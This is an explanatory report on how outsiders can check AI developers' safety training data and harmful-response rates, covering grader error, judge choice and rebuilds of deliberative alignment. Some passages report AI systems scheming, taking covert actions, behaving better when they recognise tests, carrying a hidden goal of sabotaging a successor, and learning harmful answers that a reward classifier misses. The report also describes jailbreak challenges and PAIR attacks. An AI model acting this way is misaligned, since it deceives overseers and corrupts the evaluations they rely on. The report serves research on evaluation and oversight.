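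Outsiders lost little in this case by not seeing the list of terms. Adding it to the best trained classifier did not consistently improve the results, so Chen and colleagues chose the classifier alone. Where a list does matter, the developer can publish its length, its broad categories and the share of documents it flagged. The developer can also store the terms in a separate file and publish the filtering code without them.

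### Test prompts

Anthropic told the index's researchers that it keeps some risk tests private because they contain hazardous information and because it doesn't want them to end up in training data. The second reason is sound even for harmless tests, since a model that has trained on the questions may do well by remembering the answers. But that reason doesn't apply to safety-training prompts, which are in the training data by design.

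Developers can reduce the risk of test questions ending up in training data without keeping tests secret forever. They can publish old questions after replacing them, or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets other developers find the test and remove it from their data. A canary works only if those developers look for it. Even when a test is secret, a company that holds both the test and the training data can mix them by accident, and nobody outside can check. Having an independent evaluator hold the test can address much of this problem.

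### Users and contractors

Claude 4's training data included conversations from users who had opted in, along with material from paid contractors and labelling services. People may mention their health or their employer in such conversations, and agreeing to let a company train on a conversation does not give it permission to publish the text. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats took place over eleven months. Removing personal details by hand would be impractical at that scale.

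That figure came from Anthropic's own risk report and shows how informative a total can be. Readers learned how many exchanges had run without the filters, and for how long, without seeing any of the contractors' text.

Privacy is a poor reason to withhold examples that a model generated from scratch, which make up much of modern safety data. It also doesn't justify withholding the sources of user data, because naming the product that data came from would not identify any of its users. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records that Google notifies account holders about the use of their data in training but does not disclose which sources of user data it used for its flagship model.

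### The recipe as a trade secret

The commercial argument is the broadest because it can cover every part of a recipe, and it is the only one that readily applies to sampling code, mixing ratios and training settings. Barbero and colleagues observe that better data recipes frequently drive progress in language models. Safety recipes can be valuable too, since a good selection method made a large difference in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. If a company spent months finding such a method and then disclosed it, rivals would get it for free, and the company might invest less in the next one.

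However, safety methods differ from most trade secrets because the public can benefit when rivals copy them. A rival that copies a method for teaching models to refuse harmful requests may sell a safer model, even if the inventor loses an advantage. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to weigh that public benefit. IBM and the Allen Institute for AI have also shown that organisations can disclose far more than the leading companies do. Neither sells a frontier model, though, so they have less to lose. Secrecy is also limited for companies that release weights, since Barbero and colleagues found that open-weight models reproduce some of their alignment data.

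Anthropic has given another reason that is partly about safety. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". People who think that faster AI development is dangerous may regard this as a security reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't easily separate the two motives. The same reason could apply to a data-selection method that also improves a model's mathematics, but it is hard to see how it could apply to the number of refusal examples.

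One way to sort the reasons for withholding safety data is by whether they would still apply if the developer had no competitors. Such a developer would have just as much reason to withhold weapons prompts or the parameters of a live classifier, but almost no reason to withhold a mixing ratio. Detailed statistics fall somewhere in between, because attackers could use a table showing only a dozen safety examples in some language to decide where to try first. Publishing statistics only for broad categories avoids most of that risk.

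Commercial secrecy matters most when a safety claim depends on the withheld information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the specific training processes behind the company's models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Readers can't assess this for themselves without knowing what those processes were.

A developer can be wrong about what went into its own model. While investigating a problem with Claude 4, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts (system prompts are the standing instructions a business gives a model). It did not think this was the only cause of the problem. By reporting the omission, Anthropic told the public something important about how the model was trained without releasing any of the dataset. An evaluator could have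 found the same mistake by comparing a list of the intended datasets with a log of those actually used.

Companies can also disclose more when the law requires it. The transparency index records no data size for OpenAI's models, but OpenAI (2026) published a summary of GPT-5.2's training content in July 2026 under the EU AI Act, including a section on overall data size. The types and quantities in the summary also apply to later releases in the same model's lifecycle, so OpenAI could change the safety mixture between releases without readers noticing.

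### Releasing part of a recipe

Developers can release most artifacts in some form between full publication and secrecy. For each artifact, the table lists the least restrictive release that would address its main risk.

| Artifact | Main risk if published | Least restrictive release that meets the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written weapons prompts | Hazardous content | Public counts by broad topic; full text for vetted evaluators in a secure setting |
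| Other harmful prompts | Small addition to what is already public | Download for registered researchers |
| Harmful answers in preference data | Hazardous details; training a model to comply | Public prompts and safe answers, where the prompts are not hazardous; harmful answers for vetted evaluators |
| Refusals and harmless look-alikes | Mainly commercial | Full publication, after removing personal details |
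| Live harm classifier | Attackers can search for errors unseen | Public labelling rules and error rates; monitored queries for testers |
| Classifier used only on training data | Reveals what the filter missed | Parameters for registered researchers, unless a live classifier is closely related |
| Keyword list | Index to hazardous topics | Public length, categories and share of documents flagged |
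| Current test prompts | Contamination of future training data | Public release after replacement; an independent evaluator holds the current set |
| User and contractor text | Loss of privacy | Public totals and sources; artificial examples in the same format |
| Sampling code, mixing ratio and settings | Commercial | Full publication, or confidential inspection if the company can show serious commercial harm |

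Developers mainly answer calls for publication by saying that trusted outsiders can inspect the data instead. Anthropic says its agreements let evaluators see confidential material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company gave METR all the text it had redacted from the 2025 pilot report and asked for comments on the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, sets out protocols that include a secure on-site environment.

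These arrangements undercut any claim that safety data is too sensitive for any outsider to see. They also leave the public dependent on a few evaluators, and the company can limit their access and what they publish. In the 2025 index, Anthropic said that even whether any third party had direct access to its training data was proprietary information, though naming an evaluator would reveal nothing about the data's contents.

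Some secrecy needs to be only temporary. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software companies commonly ask security researchers for the same thing. This justifies delaying publication of a weakness in a classifier until the company has repaired it, but not withholding the details permanently.

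Proxy data, which stands in for material too dangerous or private to release, lets more people take part but can mislead them. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents on which to test their classifiers, so they asked Claude models to write some, using questions from two public benchmarks, one of ordinary science and one of hazardous knowledge. On these documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with written rules scored 0.96, slightly ahead of a smaller trained classifier at 0.94. The order reversed on real pre-training data, so an outsider with only the proxy set would have picked the wrong filter. Filtering with the trained classifier alone reduced the resulting model's hazardous knowledge, but adding the prompted one as a second step left that knowledge slightly higher than with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

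## Testing the finished model from outside

An outsider who has seen none of the training data can send the finished model harmful requests and count how many it answers. The count is direct evidence for or against an outcome claim, such as the 2% rate claimed for the invented model Heron, but much weaker evidence about the training data. It also depends heavily on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful.

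### From prompts to a percentage

The tester first writes down what counts as harmful. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has the usual parts. An assessment standard describes the hazards and types of user to test and gives guidelines for judging answers. A set of prompts covers those hazards. Several language models fine-tuned for the job label whether each answer violates the standard, and people rate a small percentage of the answers to check the labels. The benchmark then converts the labels into an overall grade and a grade for each hazard.

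The prompts must be ones a safe model would refuse, and many aren't. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, they judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. A model that answers such questions gets a worse score without being less safe.

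The tester then sends the prompts and records the answers. A tester who has downloaded the weights can fix the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and can test the same version again years later. A tester with only query access is testing a product, which may include filters and hidden instructions as well as the model. A refusal may therefore come from a filter rather than from what the model learned in training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of automated judges, left out proprietary models partly because companies change or withdraw them without notice, and partly because sending harmful requests often led to suspended accounts.

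One answer per prompt may not be enough to judge how a model responds to it. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) changed with the settings for 18% to 28% of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single answer matched the verdict from many answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1.

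Testers who collect several answers to each prompt must also decide how to count them. The harmful-response rate usually counts one answer per prompt. Some researchers instead count a prompt as a failure if any of its answers is harmful, which gives a much higher figure. A developer's "2%" could come from either method. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that concluded one attack was more effective than another because it scored 89% to the other's 31%, although the 89% counted any harmful answer out of 392 and the 31% counted a single answer.

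### Errors in the grader

People can seldom read every answer, so a harm classifier or a general-purpose language model usually does the grading. Developers often keep their own classifier private, and an outsider has to use another one. Each makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. As Chouldechova and colleagues set out, the rate that a tester should expect to observe is

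observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If a classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, a model with a true rate of 5% would score 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95, or about 6.4%.

| True harmful-response rate | Observed rate | Share of flagged answers that are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 52% |
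| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 14% | 14.3% | 12% |

A true fall from 5% to 1% therefore appears as a fall from about 6.4% to 2.9%, which makes a fivefold improvement look slightly more than twofold. The grader's false alarms make up a larger share of the score as the model gets safer.

Suppose Heron's developer uses a private classifier that misses half of all harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If Heron's true rate is 4%, the developer will honestly report 2%. An outsider using the classifier in the table will report 5.5% for the same answers. Both figures are calculated correctly, but nobody outside the company can reconcile them without the private classifier, or at least its error rates.

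If the error rates are known, the tester can turn the formula round:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with both error rates estimated from a human-labelled calibration set. The correction works poorly for very safe models. If the classifier flags four of 200 harmless answers, its estimated false-positive rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 5%. An observed rate of 2.9% corrects to about 1% if the false-positive rate is 2%, about 2.1% if it is 1%, and less than zero if it is 3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number.

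The same work points out that reusing one calibration set for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it makes different mistakes on them, so one system scores 60% and the other 46%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model tested. For a private classifier, only the developer or someone it trusts can do this.

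Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If a tester sends 300 prompts and people who check every answer find none harmful, the true rate could still be near 1%, because a model with that rate would pass the test with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% to the same standard would take about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers. Comparisons need large tests too. With 300 prompts for each model and the classifier in the table, the expected rates of 6.4% and 2.9% differ by 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

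Collecting more answers to the same prompts helps less than it might seem to, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. For this reason, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, sampled eight answers to each prompt but calculated their margins of error by prompt.

### Changing the judge

Recent studies show that changing only the grader can substantially change a reported rate. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 labelled the same 190 exchanges using the same instructions. GPT-4o found that the tested models had complied with 12.1% of the requests, and GPT-5.2 found 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o labelled the answer fully compliant and GPT-5.2 did not. *MUSE* uses GPT-5.2 as its grader, partly because GPT-4o was also the attacker and one of the models under test.

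Even rewording the instructions to a single judge model can change the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model graded six models using 12 versions of its instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and the rates for four of the six models varied by more than 13 points. Most of the variation came from rephrasing that left the structure of the instructions unchanged. A developer who names its judge but keeps the instructions private is therefore withholding a detail that can more than double the measured rate.

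Judges that flag similar shares of answers can also disagree considerably about which answers to flag. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three public classifiers on models that answer using retrieved documents. LlamaGuard flagged 14% of the answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, where 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. It was 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also reports only moderate correlation between judges, so it gives results for several of them.

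*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic result. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open-weight models gave to plain and disguised harmful requests. They then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. One judge was the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. On answers to plain requests, its accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem, and on some types of request the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

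Judges fail less often in an ordinary test than those numbers suggest. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the set left out most plain refusals, which are easy to grade. But a reported harmful-response rate is based on the flagged answers, so an outsider who can have people read only some of the answers should probably start with those. Reading them removes false alarms but cannot find harmful answers that the judge missed, so some unflagged answers need checking too.

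### One classifier in three roles

The grader causes a different problem when the developer also used it in training. A harm classifier can filter the training data, score the model's answers during reinforcement learning, and grade the finished model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used Llama Guard 3 for all three, partly to keep costs down. Because Llama Guard 3 is public, anyone can examine its errors and regrade the models with another grader. If the classifier is private, outsiders may not even know it had more than one role.

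The classifier's mistakes then carry over from one stage to the next. Harmful answers it misses stay in the training data as examples of good behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the model earns a high reward for producing similar answers, and the final test counts them as safe.

In an invented example, a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, and a classifier catches 90% of those answers. Ignoring false alarms, the observed rate is 9%. The developer then trains the model against the classifier until the classifier flags nothing. The true rate might now be 1%, if training removed only the harmful answers that the classifier could detect, or 3%, if the model also learned to give more of the harmful answers that the classifier misses. The observed rate is zero in both cases. The correction formula no longer helps, because the classifier's sensitivity on this model has fallen from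 90% to zero, and a calibration set made before training would not show this drop.

Lee and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained two open-weight models with rewards from Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful, and used a separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, to look for harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. When the reward was Jev's probability, such answers became rarer in all 11 runs. In the main setting for Llama-3.1-8B, their share of the answers to harmful prompts fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. When the reward was only Jev's yes-or-no verdict, the share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs. In those two runs, the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. HarmBench has its own classifier and Jev played no part in the grading, yet a developer who looked only at this benchmark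 would have seen a safer model.

The size of that increase is uncertain. Two people labelled a sample of answers from runs that used the probability as the reward. Of the answers that Qwen3Guard had flagged but Jev had confidently passed, they judged only 13.3% harmful, and they often disagreed with each other. The sample included no answers from the yes-or-no runs. A second reference judge also found an increase in both yes-or-no runs, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

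An outside evaluator can partly avoid this circularity by using a different grader, but different graders often miss the same things. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, compared with about three if its errors had been independent of Jev's, and WildGuard missed 16. In another small sample of ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one.

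Using the same model to provide training rewards and judge the results doesn't always distort them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when reinforcement learning rewards misbehaviour, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to supply training rewards and to judge whether answers were harmful. The researchers regraded 300 requests with a DeepSeek model. The two judges agreed closely (kappa 0.88), and the comparisons between models came out the same. Regrading a few hundred answers takes little effort, and a developer with a private classifier could let an outsider do it without releasing the classifier or the training data.

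### Random seeds and test set-ups

Even with a perfect grader, testing a single trained model covers only one of the many that the same recipe could have produced. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters using 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, or saved versions of a model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, each cut to 14,624 examples. They repeated every run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, and calculated the share it fulfilled.

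In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes scored either 0.73 or 0.82, depending only on the seed. That test used a temperature of 0.7, so chance affected both the training and the answers. Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested one unchanged model five times, and the variation was larger for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average score, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single model could have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral.

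Fine-tuning on these datasets made the model substantially more harmful with every seed. Large effects can therefore be detected despite this much noise, but smaller ones need repeated runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between one model trained with the safety data and one trained without it has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points from chance alone. Training five of each and comparing the averages cuts this to about 2.5 points. Developers of the largest models are unlikely to repeat a full training run five times, so a claimed effect of a few points may rest on a single pair of models.

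Outsiders also have difficulty comparing published methods, because researchers seldom test them in the same way. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) reviewed 24 recent methods for keeping models safe during fine-tuning and found that more than 60% had been evaluated on a combination of datasets that no other method used. If one developer reports 3% and another 6%, the difference may come from the method, the fine-tuning task, the test prompts or the judge.

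Hossain and colleagues built a toolkit that tests different methods on the same tasks with the same measures. One measure counts any answer without a refusal keyword as a successful attack. Another has GPT-4o-mini rate answers for harm from 1 to 5. A model that neither refuses nor gives useful help would fail on the first measure and could do well on the second. Fraser and colleagues found an answer of roughly this kind, which their grader labelled as fulfilling a hate-speech request although the text was essentially harmless. Shared tools show such differences, but they can't include a private training recipe unless its owner supplies the data or a trained model.

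### From behaviour back to the data

Showing that safety data had an effect requires comparing the model's harmful-response rate with that of an otherwise identical model trained without the data. Part of the study by Fraser and colleagues illustrates a fair comparison. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, replaced the original answers with Llama's own, and again trained with five seeds. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. Because the questions and training method were the same, the change in answers is the likely cause.

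For a private recipe, only the developer can usually provide such a pair. Outsiders can sometimes download the pre-trained version of an open-weight model, but the finished model differs from it by all the later training, not only the safety data. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made a closer comparison in 2025, when Anthropic let it test both an early version of Claude Opus 4 and the released one. It tested for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. The released version schemed half as often as the early one when the instructions gave it no particular goal, but there was no significant change when the instructions strongly pushed a goal. The comparison could not show which data or other changes caused the difference.

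Provenance claims are even harder to verify, because different recipes can produce models that behave almost identically. For example, the OLMo 2 models that Fang and colleagues fine-tuned averaged 0.60% with the original safety data and 0.95% without it. An evaluator would need about 4,800 prompts per model for that difference to exceed the margin of error, assuming simple proportions and a perfect grader. The evaluator would then know that the models differed, but not that one had been trained on a particular file.

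Testing Heron doesn't settle claims about what SafeMix contains either. Heron may be able to explain how to make a weapon because it learned this in pre-training, even if SafeMix contains nothing on the subject, as the developer says. It may also refuse to explain when SafeMix does contain detailed weapons information, perhaps in the prompts that taught it to refuse.

Apollo Research has since argued in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that outsiders should examine training itself. It says that tests of a finished model may miss scheming if the model chooses carefully when to misbehave and evaluators can't follow its reasoning. Tests of intermediate versions might catch the behaviour while it is still visible. But they would show only what the model does in those tests, not whether the developer's training data had rewarded that behaviour.

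### Apollo Research and OpenAI's anti-scheming training

The clearest before-and-after test of a company's safety training by an outside organisation came in September 2025. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to read written safety rules and reason about them before acting. Pathmanathan and Huang, among others, have tried this method with public data. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the project, the "before" models were those already available to customers, and the researchers added the new training to them.

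Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the training used a narrow set of situations. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations that included other kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. After the training, o4-mini mentioned being evaluated in 5.5% of cases, up from 0.9%, and o3 in 4.5%, up from 2.3%. When the researchers edited o3's reasoning to remove such thoughts, covert actions became more common. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) also reports that deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2% in conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, a much smaller improvement than the thirtyfold one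 in the main tests. OpenAI measured the two differently and cautions against a direct comparison, but the gap gives some reason to doubt that the larger reduction would carry over to everyday use.

Testing each model before and after the extra training gives better evidence of an effect than testing only the finished model. However, it shows the combined effect of the rules, examples and extra training, and doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset. Giving a third model the same amount of extra training on unrelated data could help separate these effects, since extra training can itself change how a model responds to tests. During a separate OpenAI run that contained no safety training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

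In another part of the project, the researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. The resulting model mostly followed the rules, and the researchers needed additional adversarial testing to find cases where it still pursued the hidden goal. An outsider who ran only standard tests could easily have missed the earlier training. Later training can also change test results. When OpenAI gave the treated o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, so a rate measured at one stage may not hold for the model that customers eventually receive.

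Apollo knew a good deal about the training data, but not from the tests. It built training environments itself, and Apollo and OpenAI shared their training and test datasets. OpenAI also gave Apollo limited access to the models' private reasoning. Apollo could therefore confirm what the data contained, but it was somewhat less independent because it was helping to assess a method it had helped develop. Its 2026 work as an embedded evaluator at OpenAI is a separate arrangement.

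### The public challenge to Anthropic's classifiers

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its Constitutional Classifiers, the live filters for weapons information. Participants had to make a protected version of Claude answer a fixed set of questions about chemical weapons. Most failed, but a few eventually got it to answer every question.

Those successes showed that the safeguard could be broken. The many failures suggest that getting past it took considerable skill or effort, at least for the people who tried. The attempts don't provide a harmful-response rate, because participants chose their own wording and could keep trying, so the attempts were not a sample of any defined set of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish attacks that prove a failure is possible from tests that measure how often it happens.

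Anthropic had trained the classifiers largely on examples that language models wrote from a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The challenge tested the classifiers together with Claude's own refusals, so a blocked request did not show how much either had contributed. Anthropic would have had to run the same challenge without the classifiers to measure how much they added, and with classifiers trained on different examples to measure how much the training examples mattered. Participants had only the one protected system and could not check which examples Anthropic had used to train its classifiers.

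## Rebuilding a recipe from its description

Outsiders who know how a developer made its safety data, but can't see the data, can follow the same steps with their own materials. This is replication rather than reproduction, and it is mainly useful for checking claims about the data's effects.

### Deliberative alignment as OpenAI described it

OpenAI developed deliberative alignment for its o-series reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Earlier methods used written safety rules only to label training examples, so a model had to work out the rules from the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way of teaching the rules directly:

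1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Sort safety-related prompts into categories. Give the model each prompt together with the rules for its category, and record the chain of thought and the answer.
3. Have a scoring model, which can also read the rules, rate these responses, and discard the poor ones.
4. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the first model on what remains.
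5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the scoring model to supply rewards.

Deleting the rules matters because the recorded chains of thought still refer to them. To produce such a chain from the bare prompt, the model has to learn which rules apply and what they require, and nobody has to write example answers by hand.

The announcement doesn't include the prompts, the full rules, the scoring model or any code. It also doesn't give the number of examples, the score a response needed to stay in the set, or the training settings.

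OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time while refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison supports a claim about o1's behavior but doesn't show how much deliberative alignment contributed to it.

OpenAI can run the missing comparison itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, did so for the successor method that the company used in GPT-5. The older training rewarded a model for correctly choosing to comply or refuse. The newer one scores each answer between 0 and 1 for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s), and multiplies the two:

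reward = h × s

Under the new method, a seriously unsafe answer earns no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it isn't helpful. The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, pre-training data and amount of safety training, so that only the safety method differed. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, collecting four answers to each prompt. The version trained with the new method was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe as the other on plainly malicious ones.

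This is close to an ideal test of an effect claim, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat it, because it needs the company's pre-training data, its other post-training data and its users' prompts. OpenAI has also changed the recipe since 2024, so outsiders who rebuild the 2024 method are working on an older version.

### Rebuilding it from public data

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built an open version a few months after the announcement. They gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 public sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, and the researchers wrote their own policy for each, drawing on the usage policies that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic publish. DeepSeek-R1 then read every instruction alongside its policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer.

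In the last cut, GPT-4o scored each response for safety, for citing only the relevant rules and for sound reasoning, and only 2,368 responses got ten on all three. The researchers then removed examples from over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

Fine-tuning five reasoning models raised their share of safe answers on four benchmarks by an average of 40 percentage points and lowered their scores on five reasoning tests by an average of 1.1 points. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had made all of them by training Qwen or Llama models on R1's outputs. The smallest model's share of safe answers rose from 35.8% to 90.3%, and the largest model's rose from 68.4% to 96.1%.

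Part of that gain came from a low starting point. The ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen models of the same two sizes, which had been through their developer's safety training, scored 81.6% and 88.0%. The STAR-1 models scored about 8 or 9 points higher than those.

Wang and colleagues also varied parts of the recipe, which gives some idea of how much a private ingredient could matter:

- **The filter.** On two models, training on 1,000 responses with lower GPT-4o scores gave a safety rate about 12 points below that of the top-scoring 1,000.
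- **The reasoning.** Deleting the chains of thought from the training data cost three of the reasoning models an average of 18.5 points. On three ordinary models, which don't reason before answering, it helped: safety rose by 14.3 points without the chains and 10.7 with them.

An outsider who happened to choose ordinary models could therefore have concluded that the central idea of deliberative alignment was a mistake.

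OpenAI had reported better safety and fewer needless refusals at once, a result that was harder to reproduce. The STAR-1 models refused too many harmless requests that merely looked dangerous. Adding as many as 915 harmless look-alikes raised two models' answer rate on such requests from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered their safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. OpenAI's private mixture may have had a better supply of harmless prompts, or o1 may simply have been a more capable model, but outsiders can't tell which.

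Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1, their set of 1,000 examples, with SafeChain, a public collection of 40,000 safety examples with chains of thought. SafeChain's reasoning does not cite explicit policies, so it leaves out the part of the recipe that OpenAI considered new. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 random SafeChain examples gave a safety rate of 67.1%, all 40,000 gave 70.6%, and STAR-1 gave 93.3%. However, the full SafeChain set did less damage to the model's reasoning, with a score of 59.7 compared with 57.4 for STAR-1. Even STAR-1's lower-scoring examples beat SafeChain on safety, which suggests that the policies helped, not just the strict filter. The two sets also differ in their prompts, so the comparison can't isolate either cause.

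Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) were less successful in a later rebuild, described in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They stayed closer to OpenAI's text, writing detailed rules for twelve categories modeled on the company's published specifications. They took prompts from BeaverTails, used GPT-4o to sort them and to filter the responses, and kept 500 examples. They then fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models and attacked them with PAIR, an automated method that rewrites a harmful request until the model complies.

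The rebuilt method reduced PAIR's success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 44.4% to 38.0%. Training the same model to give a stock one-sentence refusal worked about as well, reducing the rate to 37.1%. For Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, the rebuilt method reduced the rate only from 84.0% to 79.9%, while stock refusals reduced it to 51.4%. Stock refusals are no substitute, because they also made both models reject many harmless requests. Still, these results give little support to the idea that studying detailed rules makes a model much harder to attack.

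Jin and colleagues got better results on most of the attacks when they replaced the detailed rules with a brief instruction and some worked cases. They think long lists of rules lead a model to match requests against the list and overlook hazards that aren't on it. But their rule-based version left out the reinforcement learning that is OpenAI's final step, and a few hundred examples may be too few to teach twelve sets of rules.

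Pathmanathan and Huang included reinforcement learning. They started from Wang and colleagues' 41,000 prompts and used seven reasoning models as teachers, which wrote the chains of thought, and six non-reasoning models as students. Teachers that gave safer answers did not reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers also badly harmed their students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost roughly half its score on mathematics and general knowledge after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

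Unsafe behaviour survived the training in every kind of pairing. The students could reason about safety and still give a harmful answer, yet when Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to the same prompt, many of the failures turned out to be exceptions among mostly safe answers. To find where the harmful ones came from, they compared each student with its own base model, the version before this training, using

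average divergence = (1/L) Σ_l D_KL(student ‖ base)

Here L is the number of tokens, and D_KL measures how far the two models' predictions for a given token differ. Unsafe answers had lower divergence, meaning that the student's predictions were closer to the base model's. The researchers then tried choosing, from eight answers, the one during which the student's internal state least resembled the base model's. On three benchmarks this cut the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28%, 31% and 35%, and it still helped after reinforcement learning, but it also lowered scores on general ability. The reduction in successful attacks makes the base model a likely source of the unsafe answers.

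### What the substitutes leave untested

Each group had to replace nearly everything that OpenAI kept.

| Part of the recipe | OpenAI | Wang and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Pathmanathan and Huang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Private reasoning model with no safety training | Five open reasoning models, 1.5B to 32B | Two open models, 8B | Six open instruction-tuned models, 0.5B to 14B |
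| Prompts | Private | 18 public sources | BeaverTails | Wang and colleagues' 41,000 |
| Rules | Internal policies | Eight policies based on companies' public ones | Twelve sets based on OpenAI's public specifications | One policy per category |
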